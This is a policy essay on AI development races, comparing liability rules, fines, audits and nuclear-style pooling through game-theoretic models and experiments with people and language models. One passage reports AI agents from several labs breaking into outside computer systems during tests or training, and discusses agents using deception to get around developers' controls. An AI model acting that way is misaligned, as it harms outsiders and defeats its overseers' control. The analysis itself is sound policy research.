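If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though developers would all earn more if they were all safe. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer beats all the safe ones.

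Han and colleagues argue that regulation does more harm than good below the lower threshold, where unsafe developers earn more as a group. But they measure welfare by the developers' own earnings, which leave out harm to anyone outside the race.

A developer that is always unsafe either wins or ties, so in this model a penalty on unsafe developers is mostly a penalty on winners. In their supplement, Han and colleagues also let a disaster destroy some of the rival's earnings, which makes the loss more like shared liability. This changes nothing when most earnings come from the prize, because the loser has almost nothing to lose, but it matters in a long race where most earnings come from the individual rounds. With a round income of 4 to share and a safety fee of 1, conditional players have the advantage over unsafe ones once p exceeds 0.25 if only the unsafe winner loses its earnings, but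 p must exceed 0.5 if the rival loses everything too. The threshold is higher because, as in the precipice model, a developer that holds back is also harmed by its rival's disaster.

### Punishing unsafe developers whether or not they win

Han and colleagues also include a simple form of regulation. In each round, an inspector may catch an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's income. This rule penalizes unsafe conduct, so a developer can incur the penalty without winning or causing harm.

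When the prize is large enough, these inspections have no effect on either threshold, because a round's income is negligible compared with the prize. In a long race, they can stop faster development that endangers nobody. With the same income and fee as before, and unsafe development one and a half times as fast, a 50 percent chance of being caught gives always-safe developers the advantage even if unsafe development carries no risk of disaster. Without inspections, two unsafe developers would earn 2 each per round, and two safe ones only 1 each. Damages avoid this mistake because a developer pays them only if its system does harm.

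Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe developers punish unsafe ones. After a rival makes an unsafe move, a punisher slows it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research, and loses some speed of its own. If both lose at least as much speed as an unsafe developer has, neither can move forward and the race never ends. When the prize is large, this gives punishers the advantage wherever unsafe play would otherwise spread against the developers' common interest. The punishment works by denying the unsafe developer the prize, but the punisher doesn't get it either.

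Han and colleagues warn that punishment can reduce innovation through over-regulation. They find that rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem in several scenarios and can speed up development while keeping it safe.

These results come from populations in which any developer is equally likely to meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead simulate networks in which a few developers compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play becomes less common in almost every setting they try. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few of its members.

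### What people did

*Falling Behind* turned this race into an online game. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs as rival companies. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5, and the player with more steps at the end received 100 points, worth £2.

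The winner could then lose all its earnings from the race in a random draw. Its chance of losing them was the share of its moves that were unsafe multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who tied split the 100 points and both faced this risk. A loser kept all its earnings, however many unsafe moves it had made.

The next table shows what a player can expect to earn if each side either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe.

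| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, each player does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one safe and one unsafe. The safe equilibrium exists only above a maximum risk of about 51.5 percent, and the unsafe one only below about 92.1 percent. On this simple analysis, players should behave differently at 10 percent than at the other two levels, but could behave the same way at 60 and 90 percent.

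The prediction changes if players can respond to each other. The researchers add conditional players, who start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. Always playing Safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can win with a single unsafe move. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent level, that move carries a 10 percent chance of losing everything but still raises the rival's expected payoff from 59 to 99 points. The only equilibrium at 90 percent is for both players to start safe and copy each other, which keeps them both safe. At 10 and 60 percent, both players are unsafe throughout.

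Only the winner faces the draw, so at 90 percent a player can do better by finishing second. A player who starts safe against an always-unsafe rival and then copies it finishes half a step behind and expects 16.6 points, while the winner expects 11.8. At 60 percent the winner expects 47.4, so finishing second on purpose is no longer the better choice.

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they didn't. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent and 55.8 percent at 60 percent. The researchers then added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One caption reverses the direction of this difference, but the paper's averages and test statistics agree.) Unsafe play was therefore only about 8 percentage points lower at 90 percent than at 10 percent,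 although the maximum risk was nine times as high. In the evolutionary model's main setting, unsafe play falls from 98 percent at the 60 percent level to 2 percent at the 90 percent level.

Even the fall of 8 points is uncertain. The three groups took part at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

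The rival's behavior predicted people's choices better than the size of the risk did. In the researchers' fullest analysis, players who had just been safe had about 80 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival's last move had been unsafe. This fits the idea that one careless competitor makes others careless. However, the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause.

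The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In the same analysis, however, players who had just been unsafe were more likely to repeat the choice when they were ahead. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the worry that a charge on a careful leader would make it reckless by pushing it into second place.

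### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, put seven language models in the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

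The models also responded differently to risk. The table shows the share of unsafe choices over whole races for the five models with published figures. For comparison, it also shows the share for people from the second round on.

| Player | Maximum risk 10 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
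| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices, was a poor predictor of the model's. When the researchers sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns, people's games covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety that people showed, including the reckless minority that matters most in a race where one unsafe competitor can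 set the pace.

The instructions given to a model could matter more than the penalty. In the models tested with different descriptions of a company's executive, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, had almost no relationship with how they played.

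It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 17 percent of those that required working out an expected payoff. A model that can't work out expected payoffs can't weigh a possible loss against the prize, as a firm must do if liability is to deter it. The models also had no money at stake, so their choices are poor evidence of how an AI company would respond to a lawsuit.

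### How the penalty differs from damages

The loss after a setback corresponds to damages under winner-only liability, but it can never exceed what the winner has earned in the game. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who wins by making only unsafe moves can still expect 12.2 points against a safe rival, more than the 5.4 it would get by playing Safe against an unsafe one. If the winner also had to give up 100 points beyond its earnings after a setback, its expected result would fall to −77.8. Damages that can make winning worse than losing produced most of liability's effect in the precipice model, but no group in the experiment faced them.

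The three groups also differed in the probability of a loss, whereas a legislature or court would mainly change the size of the loss. Players knew their exact risk from a fixed formula, and the draw followed at once. A firm has to guess how dangerous its system is, whether anyone could prove the cause of an accident, and what a court would award years later. Nobody in the game received compensation, and players could lose at most a few pounds. Their weak response to the risk is therefore a reason to doubt the models' precise predictions, but it doesn't show that large damages would fail to deter a company with lawyers and insurers.

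Neither experiment penalized the losers in any group, so the results can't show whether winner-only liability makes participants more careful than shared liability does.

### The missing treatment

A direct test would need one more version of the game, in which a setback wipes out both players' earnings instead of only the winner's, with everything else unchanged. Two players who tie must have made the same number of unsafe moves, so they face the same risk and a single random draw could settle the result for both. A third group could face own-harm liability, where each player's risk of losing its earnings depends on its own unsafe moves, whether or not it wins.

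The next table shows a player's expected earnings under each rule against a rival who always plays Unsafe, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent. The figures for the two new rules follow from the game's payoffs and don't appear in either paper.

| Strategy | Only the winner can lose | The winner's setback hits both | Each risks its own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
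| Start safe, then copy the rival | 16.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Always safe | 5.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

If only the winner can lose, the best reply to an unsafe rival is to start safe and follow half a step behind. Two unsafe players are therefore not in equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and stay safe. Under either of the other rules, the best reply to an unsafe rival is to be unsafe too. When the winner's setback hits both players, there is an equilibrium in which both are safe and another in which both are unsafe, and the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. Roussel and colleagues' choice between racing and pausing had the same structure. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, winner-only and shared losses lead to the same equilibria, so the comparison should use the 90 percent level.

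The table also shows a weakness in the winner-only rule. A player who copies an unsafe rival is unsafe in eight of nine rounds and earns more only because it finishes second and so avoids the draw. Since a real runner-up's system could also do harm, an experiment could give the loser a smaller risk instead of none.

The researchers would need to assign people to the rules at random, run all the groups at the same time, and use a larger sample. With roughly 100 to 140 people in each group, the first experiment could detect a difference no smaller than 8 percentage points. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people. Giving every player some money at the start would let the researchers charge a careless winner more than the prize. They could then measure the effect of larger damages by varying that charge while holding the risk constant.

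## Which real rules charge the winner and which charge every developer

No existing law charges a company for winning the AI race. Ordinary lawsuits come closest, because victims sue over the systems that hurt them and the winner's system has the most users. Other rules charge all large developers or make a whole industry pay for one member's accident.

The table sorts six charges by who pays and why. The Illinois charges come from Senate Bill 315, which the state enacted in 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Price-Anderson Act is the US law on nuclear accidents. The charge in the second row is only a proposal, made by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil.

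| Charge | Who pays | What triggers payment | Maximum | Closest charge in the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tort damages | The developer or deployer that a court holds responsible | Harm, usually with proof of carelessness | In practice, the firm's assets | Winner-only or own-harm liability |
| Weil's punitive damages | The firm whose system caused a limited accident | Harm that could have been far worse | No fixed sum | Winner-only or own-harm liability |
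| EU AI Act fines | A provider of general-purpose AI models | Intentional or negligent breach of the Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Inspections that punish unsafe conduct |
| Illinois penalties | A large frontier developer | A missing report or audit, a false statement, or a breach of its own safety plan | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Inspections that punish unsafe conduct |
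| Illinois audits and fees | Every large frontier developer | Being one | None stated | Flat charge |
| Price-Anderson Act | The owners of all large reactors | Damage above $500 million from an accident at any plant | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5 percent | Shared liability, split equally |

### Punitive damages for disasters that no one could pay for

Weil proposes that courts collect in advance for disasters too large for any company to pay for. When a system causes a limited accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the firm took.

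Suppose, with figures that are not Weil's, that releasing a system carries a 10 percent chance of an accident costing $50 million and a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. To make the firm account for that risk, a court would have to add $1 billion to the $50 million in compensation after the smaller accident. The firm's expected bill would then equal the total expected harm of $105 million. Many firms that could not pay $100 billion could pay $1.05 billion.

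This works only if smaller accidents are much more common than disasters. If the two were equally rare, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion too. The court would also need a good estimate of the risk of disaster. A firm that halved its accidents without making a disaster any less likely would halve its expected bill, unless the court doubled the award.

US constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in this example is 20 times. Baumann and Heine also recommended punitive damages, but to correct for the profits that racing firms take from each other, not for harm for which no court could collect damages.

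### Fines and audits for AI developers

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on these models, withholding information or refusing evaluators access, even if nobody has been harmed. The fines don't compensate victims.

The 3 percent limit is higher than the €15 million limit once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, which would be a tenth of its annual profit if its profit margin were 30 percent. The winner of a race could be fined more than a rival with few customers, but either could avoid the fine by complying. Han and colleagues modeled inspections that also punished conduct rather than harm, and these had almost no effect when the prize was large enough.

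Illinois charges developers for breaking its rules and for being large. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, these large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

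From 2027, each large developer must also pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws, but that only Illinois requires annual independent audits.

The audits and fees are close to a flat charge, since a developer pays them whether or not its system does harm. Not every developer pays them, because a well-funded laboratory with no sales and no large affiliate falls below the revenue threshold. A developer above the threshold owes the fee for as long as it operates a frontier model, even if it has stopped building better ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a fixed charge makes a firm more willing to continue development. But if audits and fees reduced an annual profit of $1 billion by $5 million, the proportional gain from another year of development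 would rise only from 0.100 to 0.1005.

The penalties give developers some reason to be careful, since breaking their own safety plan is a violation. But each developer writes its own plan, so it can reduce its risk of being penalized by promising less. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation, while the law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

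Only the state attorney general can collect these penalties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. But the Illinois law leaves other legal remedies in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary tort case, and the flat charge would come on top of any damages.

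### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all large US nuclear plants help pay for a serious accident at any one of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defenses. In return, the law limits how much they can owe.

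Each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million a year. If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, treats these payments as insurance premiums deferred until after an accident.

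The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set the current limits at $158,026,000 per reactor in total and $24,714,000 in any one year, so paying the full amount would take seven annual installments. With the first $500 million and a possible 5 percent surcharge, the pool can pay about $16.3 billion for one accident.

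Suppose an accident causes $5 billion in damage. The pool pays the $4.5 billion above the first $500 million, which is about $47 million for each of its 95 reactors. The owner of the failed reactor pays the same $47 million as everyone else, less than 1 percent of the damage. An owner who prevents an accident therefore saves the other owners almost all of the pool's cost. This is shared liability with an equal split, which produced half as much safety as winner-only liability in the two-firm Tullock contest.

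Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. They would lose the reactor in a serious accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilize the reactor and clean up. An AI company might lose less, because it could keep selling its model after an accident that hurt only outsiders. A pool for AI companies would therefore need another way to reward care, such as a right to recover its payments from the company at fault.

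No US accident has yet exhausted the first layer of insurance, so reactor owners have never had to make the deferred payments. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to about $71 million in payments. A larger accident could exceed the liability limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar accident involving three US reactors would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, and perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

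The pool's 95 reactors include one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates. Closing a reactor therefore doesn't automatically end its owner's share of the liability. In the race models, this makes a shared charge less likely to drive firms out. The law also counts several small reactors as one, so a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe up to $165.9 million, including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million.

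An AI pool could likewise charge companies equally or in proportion to revenue. Equal payments would work like the equal split in the models. Payments based on revenue would fall more heavily on the winner, and if the losers earned nothing, the winner would pay the full amount, as under winner-only liability.

### Harm before anyone has won

In most of the race models, only the winner's system can do harm. But in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside computer systems during tests or training. Entrants can therefore harm outsiders before anyone has won and before they release the system involved. Own-harm liability covers this harm, but winner-only liability would not.

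Damages for such accidents could also slow the race, because more training and testing may create more chances for something to go wrong. The earlier comparison of rules assumed that a firm's spending had no effect on its risk, so own-harm liability left effort unchanged. Suppose instead that two firms compete for a prize of 100 in the Tullock contest, and each unit of effort causes expected harm of 0.25. If each firm must pay for the harm it causes, a unit of effort costs it 1.25 instead of 1, and it chooses 20 units instead of 25.

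Winner-only liability produced the same effort in the earlier example but cut each firm's payoff from 25 to 15. Here the payoff stays at 25, because each firm spends 20 on effort and 5 on damages, the same total as without liability. The charge slows both firms without giving either a reason to leave. Each firm also benefits from taking care whether or not it wins. At an effort of 20, a precaution that halved the harm would save a firm 2.5, so it would be worth buying for 2.

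Liability during development still depends on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to a developer. The Illinois law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using models internally and to send the state regular summaries. But it defines reportable incidents narrowly. If an agent broke into an outside system without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had used deception to get around the developer's own controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer wouldn't have to report behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

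### Damages larger than a firm's assets

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The problem can be worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose an accident would cause harm of 100, and a precaution costing 5 would reduce its probability from 20 to 10 percent. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents expected harm of 10. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of 40 would save only 10 percent of 40, or 4, by taking the precaution, so it wouldn't spend the 5. Under negligence, the firm would owe nothing after an accident if it had taken the precaution, but would otherwise expect to pay 20 percent of 40, or 8, so it would spend the 5.

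In this example, strict liability works only if a firm has assets above 50, while negligence works if it has more than 25. Strict liability takes more from the winner's prize, as the first two-firm example showed, but negligence may do more to make a poorly funded firm careful. This assumes that the court knows which precautions to require and can tell whether the firm took them.

In the precipice model, full safety with two teams required damages of three times the prize. If winning were worth $1 trillion, each of the two companies would need $3 trillion in other assets to cover the damages. An AI startup may have few assets apart from its chance of winning.

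Shavell later considered two remedies, minimum assets and compulsory insurance. A minimum-asset rule would also reduce the number of competitors. If it kept out three of the five teams in the precipice model, the damages needed for full safety would fall from nine times the prize to three times. Compulsory insurance brings in an insurer's money, but the firm has a reason to take care only if its premium or its share of the loss reflects its own risk. Tan proposed that companies about to deploy an AGI pay a deposit. This would avoid the need to collect money afterwards, but a company would have to raise it first.

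Sharing damages looks better when each firm has limited assets. Suppose the winner's system could cause harm of 80 in the two-firm Tullock contest with safety costs, but each firm can pay only 40. Victims get 40 if only the winner is liable, and the full 80 if the firms split the damages equally. The firms choose a safety level of 0.5 under either rule, because an accident costs the winner 40 in both cases.

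An equal split therefore doesn't reduce care in this contest once each firm's share is as large as its assets. But effort stays at 25 and each firm's payoff is zero, as when each firm owed the full 40. In the precipice model, where carelessness improves a team's chance of winning, charging only the winner still produced more safety when assets were limited.

### Who bears the charge in the end

The company that pays damages may recover some of the money from its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy studies a provider and the businesses that build on its AI model. Both sides can reduce accidents by training the model on more safety data, and they bargain over the access fee.

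In the basic version, only the businesses bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model is worth more to the businesses, so it can charge them a higher fee. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* then adds a law that makes the provider liable too. The law's effects depend on both the costs that more safety training can reduce and the costs that remain however much anyone invests.

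A new liability that training can reduce makes safety training more valuable. A liability that remains regardless lowers the margin on each sale, meaning the gap between the most any customer would pay and the cost of production with a perfectly trained model. A lower margin reduces sales, so there is less business to protect by investing in safety. In Tsoy's formula, the incentive to invest is proportional to

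margin × avoidable accident cost.

If a new liability raises the avoidable cost by half, investment increases as long as the unavoidable part takes less than a third of the margin. If it takes half, the product of the avoidable cost and the remaining margin falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its former level, and investment falls too. Damages that a provider can avoid by being careful therefore do more to raise investment than damages it would owe anyway.

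The outcome is different if the law only moves existing liability from the businesses to the provider. Suppose a business pays a fee of 10 per unit and expects accidents to cost it another 3. If the law moves 2 of that cost to the provider, the fee rises to 12. The business still pays 13 in total, the provider keeps the same profit, and nobody changes their investment in safety. Rules about which company a victim can sue may therefore matter less than they seem to, at least when the companies can bargain freely and pay what they owe.

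If the liability is new, Tsoy's bargaining formula implies that the two sides share it. With equal bargaining power and unchanged investment, a new expected cost of 2 per unit raises the fee by about 1. The businesses then pass part of that increase on to their customers. With two businesses whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), each extra unit of cost raises the price by 0.6. Businesses in closer competition pass on more, about 0.81 with five businesses and a value of 0.8.

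If a provider passed half of its expected damages on to customers, liability would have less effect on the race. In the Tullock example where damages reduced the prize from 100 to 80, the prize would fall only to 90, and each firm would spend 22.5 on the race instead of 20. Liability could still encourage care, because in Tsoy's model customers pay more for a safer system. Providers would find it harder to pass on costs if customers could switch to a rival the law didn't cover.

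Flat charges are harder to pass on to customers. A fixed sum doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a company that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. In Tsoy's model, a fee for each token (a small unit of text that an AI model processes) makes businesses produce less, while a fixed subscription does not. By the same reasoning, the cost of the Illinois audits should fall mainly on developers' owners, while damages that grow with use should fall partly on customers.

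Taxpayers may also bear the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act, contractors that run the US Department of Energy's nuclear facilities can owe up to $16.6 billion for an accident, but the department reimburses them in full. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law allows the department to fine contractors for safety violations and lets prosecutors bring criminal charges against their employees and directors. A government that promised to cover the damages an AI company owed would need similar penalties, since liability alone would no longer deter the company.

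### When rules cover only one level of the supply chain

The companies in an AI supply chain can also respond to a rule by leaving safety work to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI for one field, such as medicine or law. The developer chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

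A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. Suppose, with figures not taken from the paper, that without regulation the developer raises safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 10. If the developer stopped at 2, the specialist would stop at 8, and the developer would lose revenue. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach 9, the developer can stop at 2, knowing that the specialist must still raise safety to 9. The final product then reaches 9 instead of 10.

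Laufer and colleagues prove that some rules have this effect in a broad class of games where costs rise with the square of investment, but only when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached without regulation. A minimum for the developer alone never has this effect. Minimums for both companies can have it, but well-chosen ones can increase safety and leave both better off. Each company can then invest more without worrying that the other will leave the work to it.

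Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect. In his model, a safety minimum for the businesses changes nothing if they would have met it anyway, and a higher one never reduces total investment in safety. He attributes the difference to the other model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining among the businesses. In both models, very strict rules can drive companies away. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and a race between providers, so it is better evidence about everyday accidents than about the disasters in the precipice model.

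A negligence standard is a liability rule, but it can work like these minimums because a company that meets it owes nothing. If courts applied a low standard only to the businesses that adapt AI models, developers might leave more of the safety work to those businesses. The Price-Anderson Act puts all liability to the public on reactor owners, and a similar rule for AI would put it on the companies that deploy the systems. The Illinois audits instead apply to developers, and neither model shows that a minimum at that level reduces safety.
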